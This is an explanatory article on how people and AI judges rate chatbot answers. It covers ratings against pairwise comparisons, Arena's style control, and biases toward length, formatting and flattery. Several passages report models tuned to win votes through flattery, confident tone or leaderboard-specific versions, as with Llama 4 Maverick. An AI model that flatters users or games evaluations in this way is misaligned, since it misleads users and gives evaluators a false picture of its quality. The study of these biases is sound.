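
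The median comparison took 2.87 seconds, and the median grade took 6.33 seconds. Assessors saw the same page in several comparisons, which saved reading time, but a comparison that included a new page still took only 3.89 seconds.

Assessors also agreed with each other more often when they compared pages than when they graded them. To measure this, Carterette and colleagues turned grades into preferences for the page with the higher grade and broke ties with a simulated coin toss. Their tables imply that two assessors agreed about 75% of the time when comparing directly and about 64% when the preference came from grades. Grades would have produced the higher agreement if, instead of the coin toss, assessors had chosen between the tied pages themselves and agreed more than 80% of the time.

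The assessors agreed least on the middle grades. When one assessor called a page "bad", another agreed 58% of the time, compared with only 29% for "good". A yes-or-no form with its cutoff in the middle of the scale would therefore divide pages where these assessors' agreement was lowest.

One problem with scores is that people use the same scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, found that raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One rater gave an extreme score, 1 or 5, to 10% of items, while another did so for 81%. The experts' rankings were closer to the group's consensus when they compared items in pairs.

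Comparisons don't always have this advantage for chat answers. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers, half from a collection about helpfulness and half from one about harmlessness. The students rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose a favourite from each pair or neither. Two students judged every item. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences that included how strongly they preferred an answer. On which answer was better, agreement was 0.38 from ratings and 0.40 from comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons give better data.

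### The same answers, rated and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran the best-known test of whether ratings of single chat answers agree with comparisons between pairs, reported in *Peering Through Preferences*. Paid online workers rated 1,000 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 model, one at a time from 1 to 7. Other workers compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. Each task had 13 workers, with four judging each item. The instructions for both tasks mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and left room for personal judgement.

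The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences. If the first answer had a higher rating than the second, it counted as the winner. They combined the verdicts of three workers in each form, which gave this result for the 500 pairs:

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
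| **Ratings: first higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| **Ratings: second higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| **Total** | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

The verdict was the same in both forms for 40.6% of pairs (13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2) and different for about 59%. The paper's abstract rounds the second figure to 60% and says that the two forms "significantly disagree", which could suggest that people chose A in one form and B in the other.

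Most of the disagreement is milder than that. In 45.0% of pairs, one form produced a tie and the other a winner. The ratings favoured one answer and the comparison the other in 14.2% of pairs (7.8% plus 6.4%), or about 71 of the 500.

Many of the one-sided ties may come from rounding. When Bansal and colleagues checked how well raters agreed, they averaged three ratings and rounded to a whole number. The large share of equal ratings suggests that they did the same here. Answers averaging 5.67 and 6.33 would both become 6 and tie, even though the raters leaned towards the second.

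The match is still poor. The two forms agreed in 40.6% of pairs, only a little more than the 33% or so expected by chance from the totals in the table. Where both forms produced a winner, the winners differed in about a third of cases.

### How much of this is the form?

Different people did the rating and the comparing, so some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons must come from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between workers on the comparisons by checking one worker's verdict against the majority of three others. They gave full credit for a match and half credit when only the worker or only the majority called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%.

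Scoring their 500-pair table in the same way gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. So the ratings and the comparisons agreed about as well as a worker agreed with other workers doing the same task. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because two panels of three should agree more often than one person and a panel, as some individual quirks cancel out. So the form probably did have some effect, but we can't tell much about the size of that effect from the 59% figure.

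Dsouza and Kovatchev's design is better suited to the question, because the same people used both forms. Half credit can be worked out from their results too:

| Verdicts compared | Same | One-sided tie | Reversed | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues: different people, different forms | 40.6% | 45.0% | 14.2% | 63.1% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: same person, different forms | 60% | 28% | 12% | 74% |
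| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two people, both comparing | 59% | 22% | 19% | 70% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two people, both rating | 54% | 32% | 14% | 70% |

When the same student judged answers both alone and side by side, the two verdicts favored opposite answers on 12% of pairs. When two students both judged the answers side by side, they favored opposite answers on 19%. In this study, the choice of student affected the verdict at least as much as the way the answers were presented.

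Even the 12% isn't all due to the form, because people don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chat answers again three days after first comparing them. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called the answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Bansal and colleagues similarly found that pairs with matching verdicts had larger gaps between their ratings. When two answers are close, a second judgement may differ from the first, whichever form it takes.

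Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two forms measure different things. They point out that the items two students strongly disagreed on in one form were rarely the same in the other. If some answers were simply hard to judge, students should have disagreed on them in both forms. But with only two students per item, strong disagreements are partly due to chance, and chance disagreements would also occur on different items each time.

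Random reversals mostly cancel out in a satisfaction rate or win ratio over hundreds of prompts. A shift like the one in the dictionary experiment doesn't, because it pushes many raters in the same direction. Finding such a shift takes many verdicts on each answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and another 12,500 pairwise judgements.

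### Does the test favour models trained on the same kind of verdict?

Bansal and colleagues looked for a consistent shift by testing whole systems. They trained two reward models, which predict how a judge will react to an answer, one on ratings and the other on comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, produced both sets of training data. For each of 553 new requests, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

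People then judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In the pairwise test, with half credit for ties, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. The reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the answers one at a time instead, and the higher rating counted as a win, the order changed:

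| How people judged the answers | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings from 1 to 7 | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Each system did better in the test that matched its training. The system trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points in the pairwise test, while the system trained on ratings led by only 0.7 points when people rated answers alone. With 553 prompts, the standard error of such a lead could be as large as 3 points, so the 0.7-point lead could easily be noise, and the 5.9-point lead is about two standard errors. A cautious reading is that training on comparisons gave a clear advantage only when people compared answers. A company that trains its model on pairwise votes and then reports a win ratio may therefore be using the measure on which its model looks best.

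### Rating an answer with the rival in view

A pairwise choice differs from a single rating in both the kind of verdict the rater gives and the presence of a second answer. Bansal and colleagues separated these effects with a third form, in which raters saw both answers and scored each from 1 to 7. The preferences derived from these scores disagreed with those from single ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Both sets of ratings used the same scale, as in Hsee's experiments, and only the presence of the rival differed.

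The 58% needs the same caution as the 59%, because it doesn't separate ties from reversals, or the rival's effect from ordinary disagreement. But it shows that scores collected in pairs can't simply replace scores collected singly. A rater might say yes to the plain Lisbon plan alone, but find it too thin after reading a rival plan with opening times and ticket prices.

Companies often collect scores and preferences in the same session. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, describes raters who see a prompt with two answers, score each answer from 1 to 5, and then say which they prefer. This is efficient, and scoring first may make raters read both answers properly. But if a company published the share of answers scoring 4 or 5 as its satisfaction rate, that rate would depend partly on which rival it had chosen. It would not be comparable with the rate of another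 company that showed raters one answer at a time.

### Which form favours style?

According to the abstract of *Peering Through Preferences*, people give higher ratings to denser answers, meaning those with more information, but prefer accuracy when they compare two answers.

An example in the same paper shows the opposite. Workers who compared two answers chose the second for its density and found the first dull. Workers who rated the answers one at a time marked the second down heavily because it was too dense and didn't seem to follow the instructions. They gave the first an average score for partly following the instructions.

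The claim about density and accuracy rests on explanations that workers gave for a few examples, and at least one of those examples contradicts it. The paper's figures on length don't show whether the claim is true. In the human comparisons, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and high-rated answers were about as long as low-rated ones. But length is only a rough guide to density, and the researchers had capped answers at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so a long answer had little room to win by its length.

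Hsee's theory doesn't settle the question either, because some aspects of style are easy to evaluate alone and others are hard. A warm opening or a tidy layout is pleasant on its own, like an undamaged cover, while a missing fact is easy to overlook until another answer includes it. On these examples, single ratings should favour style and comparisons should favour substance. But a rater may not know whether a 300-word answer is too long until they see a 100-word answer beside it, and length may then decide their vote.

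Comparing answers can also help or hurt a rater's judgment of accuracy. Suppose one answer says that cooked rice keeps for a day in the fridge and another says a week. A rater might accept either one alone. Seeing the contradiction could prompt the rater to look up the correct figure, or to trust whichever answer sounds more confident. The human evidence here doesn't show that either form of rating is generally less affected by style.

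### AI judges

The evidence is clearer for AI judges. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *The Comparative Trap* that AI judges tend to favour wordy answers and an authoritative tone, and that both biases are worse when the judge compares two answers than when it scores them separately.

Another experiment took lower-quality answers and added features that an AI judge favors. These distractors flipped about 35% of the judge's pairwise preferences but only about 9% of its absolute scores. A small advantage may be enough to decide a close comparison but too small to change an answer's score. If so, the coarse scale that makes single scores poor at separating good answers also makes them less sensitive to distractors.

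GPT-3.5-Turbo also gave inconsistent verdicts when Bansal and colleagues used it as a judge. Its ratings and comparisons differed on 58% of 42,000 pairs, almost the same as the human figure, but direct reversals made up only 8.9%. It produced more ties than the human raters in both ratings and comparisons. Some of its pairwise ties came from contradictory choices, because the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its preference changed.

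Jeong and colleagues propose a compromise in which the judge reasons about each answer separately before comparing them. This made the judge better at a test with deliberately misleading answers, and it also beat scoring each answer alone on an ordinary test. Cohere's human raters similarly score the answers before choosing between them, but they can see both answers from the start.

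## How much does style sway side-by-side votes?

Longer, friendlier or more heavily formatted answers tend to win side-by-side votes in most of the data. Researchers can check this because leaderboards that collect these votes usually keep the answers too. The size of the effect depends on who votes and how researchers measure style, and votes alone can't show whether people liked the style itself or something that came with it.

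The best-known way to measure the effect is style control, which LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced in August 2024. The announcement, *Does style matter?*, discusses why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. LMSYS suspected that voters were rewarding length and formatting.

### How style control works

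An ordinary Bradley-Terry score depends only on wins and losses. Style control adds terms for differences between the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

As before, ξ is a model's strength. Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, or the number of headings, lists or bold passages). Each γ is a coefficient that measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. A computer finds the strengths and coefficients that together best fit all the votes.

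LMSYS measures the difference in length as a share of the combined length:

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

If one answer has 500 tokens and the other has 300, the difference divided by the total is 200/800, or 0.25. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500, where few readers would notice it. LMSYS then rescales each feature to have a standard deviation of 1 across all votes, which makes the coefficients comparable.

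The regression can separate a strong model from a wordy one because the same model's answers vary in length. If model A beats model B mostly on prompts where A writes much more, the regression raises the length coefficient, but if A wins just as often when its answers are short, it raises A's strength score instead.

Suppose model A wins 60% of decisive votes against model B, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. With the length coefficient of 0.249 that LMSYS found, style control would predict that A wins only 54% of decisive votes when the answers are equally long, and would attribute the rest of A's lead to length.

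### What LMSYS found in 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression three ways, using all four features, only formatting, or only length. It measured formatting by counting Markdown elements, which chat sites display as headings, lists and bold text.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
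| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length sways votes more than any other style feature. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins about 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the same difference in lists. The list coefficient more than triples when the regression leaves length out, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then includes some of the effect of length.

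A shift from 50% to 56% is modest for a single vote, but it can change a ranking if one model's answers are consistently longer. The shift equals about 43 points on Arena's rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

When LMSYS controlled for all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th, while ChatGPT-4o stayed first. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose "substantially", but the model is 6th both before and after in its table of overall ranks.

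The style feature that most affects votes overall is not always the one that most affects a particular model's rank. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th.

### Emoji and tone

By April 2025, newer models had become more emotionally expressive, and the site, by then called LMArena, wanted to know whether this won votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji count and tone to the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified tone into five categories, from "very negative" to "very positive".

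Length was still by far the strongest feature, with a coefficient of 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one. Emoji made almost no difference once the regression accounted for the other features (−0.004). Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

The unadjusted effect looks larger, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures also reflect other differences between the answers. For example, better models may also be friendlier.

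Oddly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%. Accuracy, rather than tone, may explain this. In LMArena's examples, the "very negative" answer bluntly but correctly tells a user that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense, while the "negative" answer criticises the wording of a puzzle about Sally's sisters and then gets the puzzle wrong. Two examples are only weak evidence for this explanation.

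### What the leaderboard does now

The site has since shortened its name to Arena. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the style-controlled ranking has been the site's default view since May 2025. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

LMArena had said it would soon add sentiment control to every category. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers July 2025 to October 2026, doesn't mention it. Huang and colleagues, who copied Arena's method for their own leaderboard, used the four original features. So the default ranking probably still doesn't adjust for emoji or tone.

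In August 2025, Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry ranking the default for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and found two new biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the regression, as it does for style.

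Arena sells evaluations to companies, including the developers whose models it ranks, so it has a commercial interest in people trusting its rankings.

### Do other voters behave the same way?

Scale AI, which sells human feedback data to AI developers, launched a rival leaderboard in September 2025. Its technical report, *SEAL Showdown* (2025), describes a different way of collecting votes. People use a chat app for their own purposes, and Scale occasionally invites them to compare the model they are talking to with another. They can decline before seeing either answer.

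The voters are verified users with a median age of 31, and 89% have a college degree. About a third live in Asia and a quarter in North America. Around 60% took part in three comparisons or fewer, so a few enthusiasts don't dominate the results.

These voters also preferred longer answers. The left-hand answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If an answer's side doesn't affect votes, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer had a win ratio of 77%. But 2,000 tokens is an extreme gap, roughly 1,500 words, and the figure doesn't adjust for which models wrote the long answers.

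Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that people may associate a wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured difference could be responsible. Its adjustment accounts for loading time as well as length and formatting. If slow models write better answers because they reason for longer, the adjustment penalises them for useful reasoning.

With all the adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st. Small effects can move models this far because the scores are close. Only 34 points separate the six models below GPT-5 Chat in the adjusted ranking.

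In France, bold text mattered more than length. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. They adjusted for 13 features at once, including some that Arena leaves out, such as how varied an answer's vocabulary is. For two otherwise equal answers, a difference of one standard deviation corresponds to these win ratios:

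| Feature | Win ratio |
|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | 53.9% |
| More bold text | 52.6% |
| Greater length | 52.0% |

The length figure isn't directly comparable with Arena's, because Zilinskas and colleagues don't divide the difference in tokens by the total. A 20-token gap therefore counts the same for long answers as for short ones.

Bold text was much less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. A difference of one standard deviation in bold text corresponded to 15.8% higher odds of winning after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds when the user had asked at least one follow-up. Perhaps voters rely less on formatting once they have seen how a model handles corrections. But users choose when to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

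These adjustments can move a model many places in a ranking. On 27 July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st on Compar:IA's public leaderboard and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Huang and colleagues collected votes at a machine-learning conference and online for a contest in which AI agents trained ten chat models. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. In the second round, a reference model from NVIDIA won 39 comparisons against the model that GPT-6 Astra had trained and lost 18, a win ratio of 68%. Yet the two models' style-controlled ratings were almost equal, at 1,061 and 1,054, so the ratings alone don't show that voters clearly preferred one of them.

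### Errors and admitted limits in 2023

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much voters cared about properties that are harder to count than length and formatting, such as friendliness, humour and accuracy. They took 5,240 pairs of answers from early Chatbot Arena votes and had GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, assess each answer on 28 properties. They measured a 29th, length, by word count. They then used a regression to estimate how often an answer would win if it did better on one property and the two answers were otherwise equal.

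People were not very sensitive to errors. An answer with fewer severe errors would win 62.9% of the time, one with fewer moderate errors 52.5%, and one with fewer minor errors 49.0%, which is no advantage. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the answer with fewer severe errors won 76.2% of the time.

That comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, because GPT-4-Turbo also compiled the list of errors. Its votes would tend to match its own list, while a voter who disagreed with the list about a fact would look insensitive to errors. Four of the researchers checked the list and agreed with 85.1% of the errors on it.

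Voters also favoured answers that supported their opinions, and they disliked answers that admitted a limit, especially in casual conversation and in reply to unsafe requests. For unsafe requests, admitting a limit often meant refusing to help, so a dislike of refusals may explain part of this result.

Li and colleagues also tested whether instructing models to show the three properties that judges liked most would win votes. Two of the researchers compared the answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on only 80 requests. Across four models, the instructions raised the win rate by between 0 and 3.75 percentage points, or at most three requests. Telling GPT-3.5-Turbo to show the three least popular properties had a much larger effect, cutting its win rate from 23.75% to 3.75%.

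These comparisons used models and voters from 2023, so the exact percentages are out of date. Some of the pattern still appears in newer data. Prolific's 2026 analysis, *The State of HUMAINE*, finds that answers with appropriately cautious wording are slightly less likely to win than more confident ones.

### Evidence that substance matters more

That analysis is also the strongest recent evidence that voters care more about substance than style. Prolific recruits people for online studies. According to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, it sells access to them and runs specialised evaluations, so, like Scale, it profits from demand for human judgements.

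Petrova, Gordon and Blindow describe the original study, HUMAINE, in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. It had 23,404 participants from 22 demographic groups in the US and UK, and 28 models. Each participant talked to two anonymous models about a topic of their choice. They then compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and trust, ethics and safety, and chose an overall winner.

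Only 10% of participants called a tie on the overall winner, but 65% called one on trust, ethics and safety. A clear overall preference is therefore weak evidence that the voter noticed a difference in trustworthiness.

By June 2026 Prolific had 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models. It looked for two kinds of win. In a "taste win", the more effective answer won without being wordier or more flattering. In a "cheap win", the winner was less effective but wordier or more flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1.

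This ratio leaves out most of the votes. Prolific reports that cheap wins made up 6.6% of contests in mid-2025 and that taste wins were about 10 percentage points more common, so together they covered only about a quarter of votes. The rest fit neither definition, for example because the winner was both more effective and more flattering. By 2026, cheap wins had risen to nearly 9% and the gap had narrowed to about 6 points, which implies a ratio of roughly 1.7 to 1. Prolific attributes this to models becoming closer in substance, so that style decides more of the contests.

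Prolific also estimated the effect of each feature after accounting for the overall strength of the models. For a difference of one standard deviation, its figures imply these win ratios:

| Feature | Win ratio |
|---|---|
| Better at achieving the user's goal | 56% |
| More flattering | 53% |
| More verbose | 49% |

Flattery slightly helps an answer win votes, even though it barely correlates with how well the answer achieves the user's goal. Verbosity slightly hurts, which seems to contradict the results from Arena and Scale.

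Prolific and Arena may disagree because they measure different things. Prolific used AI judges to score the features in its analysis, and a judge asked about verbosity may be marking padding, whereas Arena counts tokens. Prolific says that long answers win when they are long because they are complete, but lose when they are wordy and empty. If so, voters can dislike padding and still choose the longer answer most of the time.

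The use of AI judges also limits the main finding. "Substance" here means that an AI judge rated the answer as achieving the user's goal. People in the analysis often agreed with the judge about this, but both could miss the same factual error.

Prolific made its own style-controlled ranking by removing the estimated effects of flattery, length and unjustified confidence. This ranking correlated at 0.99 with the ordinary one, though Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5th to 10th. In France, controlling for all 13 features changed the ranking far more, moving 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

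### Is style part of a good answer?

Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on training models with human feedback, says in *Beyond “Just Style”* that style is bound up with the information itself. He argues against the idea, which style control can seem to imply, that style is a distraction from what matters. A popular history book such as *Sapiens* can retell known events and still be worth reading because of how it tells them. He applies the same argument to chat models, and thinks that if training makes a model more fun to use, its developer has delivered something of value.

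He compares two versions of a model called Tülu 3, each explaining how models learn from human feedback. The version with extra training on human preferences gives similar information but divides it into numbered points with bold labels. The result is longer and easier to scan. A student revising for an exam might reasonably prefer it, even if it contains no new facts.

Lambert also explains why this training makes answers longer. On average, the people who label the training data prefer full answers to terse ones, and long answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. Training a model to match that average preference makes it wordier, even for users who want short answers.

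He thinks some styles that win votes are good, but that many developers took this training much too far and published misleading or meaningless scores. His favourite example of good style, Meta's Llama 3, did well on Arena partly because it was more succinct and clever than other models of the time. Adjusting scores for length and formatting would hardly change the advantage a model gains from that kind of charm.

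Whether to adjust for style depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use will read its answers with their headings and jokes, so the unadjusted ranking is more relevant. The adjusted ranking may be a better guide for a company that will put the answers into its own template or tell the model to be brief.

### What style control can't separate

Style control adjusts only for the features that researchers include in the regression, so the adjusted score may not reflect substance alone. Arena's four features don't cover humour, flattery or a confident tone, so a model that wins votes through these keeps the benefit in its adjusted score.

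The adjustment can also remove too much. Suppose voters care only about useful facts, not length. Model A includes more facts than its rivals, so its answers are longer. The regression has no term for facts, so it attributes some of A's wins to length and lowers A's adjusted score. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, giving the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

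The French data offer some evidence that extra length adds useful content. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% when the answers were short, but by only 6.3% when they were long. This is what one would expect if short answers leave out things people need and extra words become less useful once those things are included.

Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' contest, the median answer from the model DeepSeek's agent trained grew from 61 tokens to 508 between the two rounds. The model's gap to NVIDIA's model shrank from 207 rating points to 35, even with style control. Either the longer answers contained more of what voters wanted, or the single length coefficient used for all answers was too small to account for such a large change in length.

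A single coefficient averages the effect of style across all tasks, so it can adjust too much for some and too little for others. Bold text may help readers find the main point in a long explanation, but it has little purpose in a translation. In the French data, bold text was associated with more wins in eight of nine kinds of task. The exception was translation, where the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a benefit.

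Zilinskas and colleagues also found no evidence that their adjusted rankings agreed better with tests of capability than the raw ranking did. They recommend publishing both rankings because the difference between a model's two ranks shows how much its position depends on the measured features, though it doesn't show which rank is right.

An experiment could separate the effects of style and substance more clearly. Arena could show the same answer to some voters with bold text and headings, and to others as plain paragraphs, always against the same rival. Any consistent difference in win ratio would then come from the formatting. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them.

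## Can a model win more often without knowing or reasoning better?

A model can win more comparisons through a change that adds nothing to its knowledge or reasoning, such as a more confident tone. But when models differ widely in ability, the ones that answer more test questions correctly usually win more comparisons too.

### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups trained small public models on ChatGPT's answers, a method called imitation, and reported that the results came close to ChatGPT. The makers of Vicuna, one such model, estimated that it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models.

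They started with base models, which can continue a text but haven't learned to act as assistants. They trained these on ChatGPT answers that were already online, including about 50,000 conversations from a sharing site. Then 71 paid online workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. Three workers judged each pair and could call the answers equal. The researchers left out programming questions and prompts in other languages because the workers couldn't judge them reliably.

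The workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure includes ties, so it doesn't show that the imitators did as well as ChatGPT. If they won 30% of comparisons, tied 40% and lost 30%, their win ratio would be 50%. If they won 15%, tied 55% and lost 30%, it would be 33%.

Even a win ratio of 33% would be impressive for such small models, but they did much worse on tests with an answer key. One of these was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on topics covered by Wikipedia, where ChatGPT scored 31. The table shows scores for base models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

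| Extra training | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad mix produced the models that workers liked, but it lowered scores on the test of factual questions. It also did not improve scores on tests of academic subjects or programming. Training on 6,000 questions in the style of the factual test did help on that test, so imitation can teach a narrow skill.

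The broad mix mainly taught the models to write like ChatGPT. On prompts where ChatGPT used a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the imitator 81%. ChatGPT used a list again 83% of the time when it answered the same prompts a second time. GPT-4 classed 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, and 98% of the imitator's. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitator both explain a technical method with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct and the imitator's is completely wrong.

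Gudibande and colleagues conclude that workers without expertise or much time missed errors in confident, well-organised answers. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The workers judged answers to different prompts from those in the benchmarks, so the benchmark scores don't show how many errors the workers missed.

The models may also have lost less knowledge than their fall on Natural Questions suggests. The test requires an exact match with the expected answer, so a model trained to reply in chatty sentences can lose marks even when its reply contains the right answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the tests.

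The imitators did get better at following instructions, which the base models often failed to do. That is an improvement in substance, so the workers weren't rewarding style alone. The experiment shows that a model can become much more appealing, and somewhat more useful, without learning new facts. The models are far weaker than today's, so the 70% figure is now only of historical interest.

### Llama 4 Maverick

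Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That score put the model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed the ranked version was the one they could download, but it wasn't.

LMArena responded with a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog and dated to 8 April (Willison, 2025). The site identified the entry as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version customised to appeal to human voters, and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and promised to test the released version.

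The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the published answers as long, heavily formatted and full of emoji. The released version lacked this style, and on 12 April it ranked 32nd. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that tuning a version of Maverick for the top of the leaderboard had been "relatively easy". In the passage Willison quotes, Zuckerberg adds that the released version had "no tuning for that at all".

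The episode shows that further training aimed at voters can move a model about 30 places. It doesn't show whether the experimental version was also more capable than the released one. Finding out would require giving both versions the same tests with answer keys, but the independent scores that The Decoder reports are for the released version.

The 32nd place also doesn't show that the released version was weak. Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index, gave it 49 points, one fewer than GPT-4o and more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zuckerberg pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he called a great model, wasn't near the top of the leaderboard either. The Decoder notes that many models' scores were very close, so a small difference in votes could change a model's rank a lot.

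Length and formatting explain only part of the experimental version's success. With style control, it fell from 2nd to 5th, still far above the released version. The votes don't show whether the rest of its success came from its jokes and enthusiasm, which style control doesn't measure, or from more helpful answers.

### Choosing the version that voters like

A developer can also gain by testing many versions and publishing only the best one's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. The best score among 27 will be partly luck, since even identical models would get slightly different scores. Choosing the top scorer will also favour whichever version voters really prefer, for good reasons or bad.

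Arena replied that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tested versions and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead over an otherwise equal model corresponds to a win ratio of 51.6%, so luck alone would be a minor problem. Arena also maintains that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements". That is true if "improvement" means anything voters prefer, which would include a friendlier tone.

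Singh and colleagues also found that when they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena-style tests, but weaker evidence that it helps on the real leaderboard. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

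Arena (2026) now requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule would prevent a repeat of the Maverick episode, but developers can still tune the released model for votes.

### Evidence that correct answers win

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that ranking models by pairwise comparisons usually gave a similar order to ranking them by correct answers. The two rankings should differ greatly if style decided most comparisons. They took five benchmarks with known answers and removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so that models had to write their answers out. They ranked 10 to 27 models on each benchmark by accuracy. Then they showed pairs of answers to a judge that didn't have the answer key,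 and ranked the models again from its choices with the Bradley-Terry formula.

The table shows how many pairs of models the two rankings put in opposite order.

| Benchmark | Models | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 12 | 6.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 7.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 13 | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10 | 8.9% |
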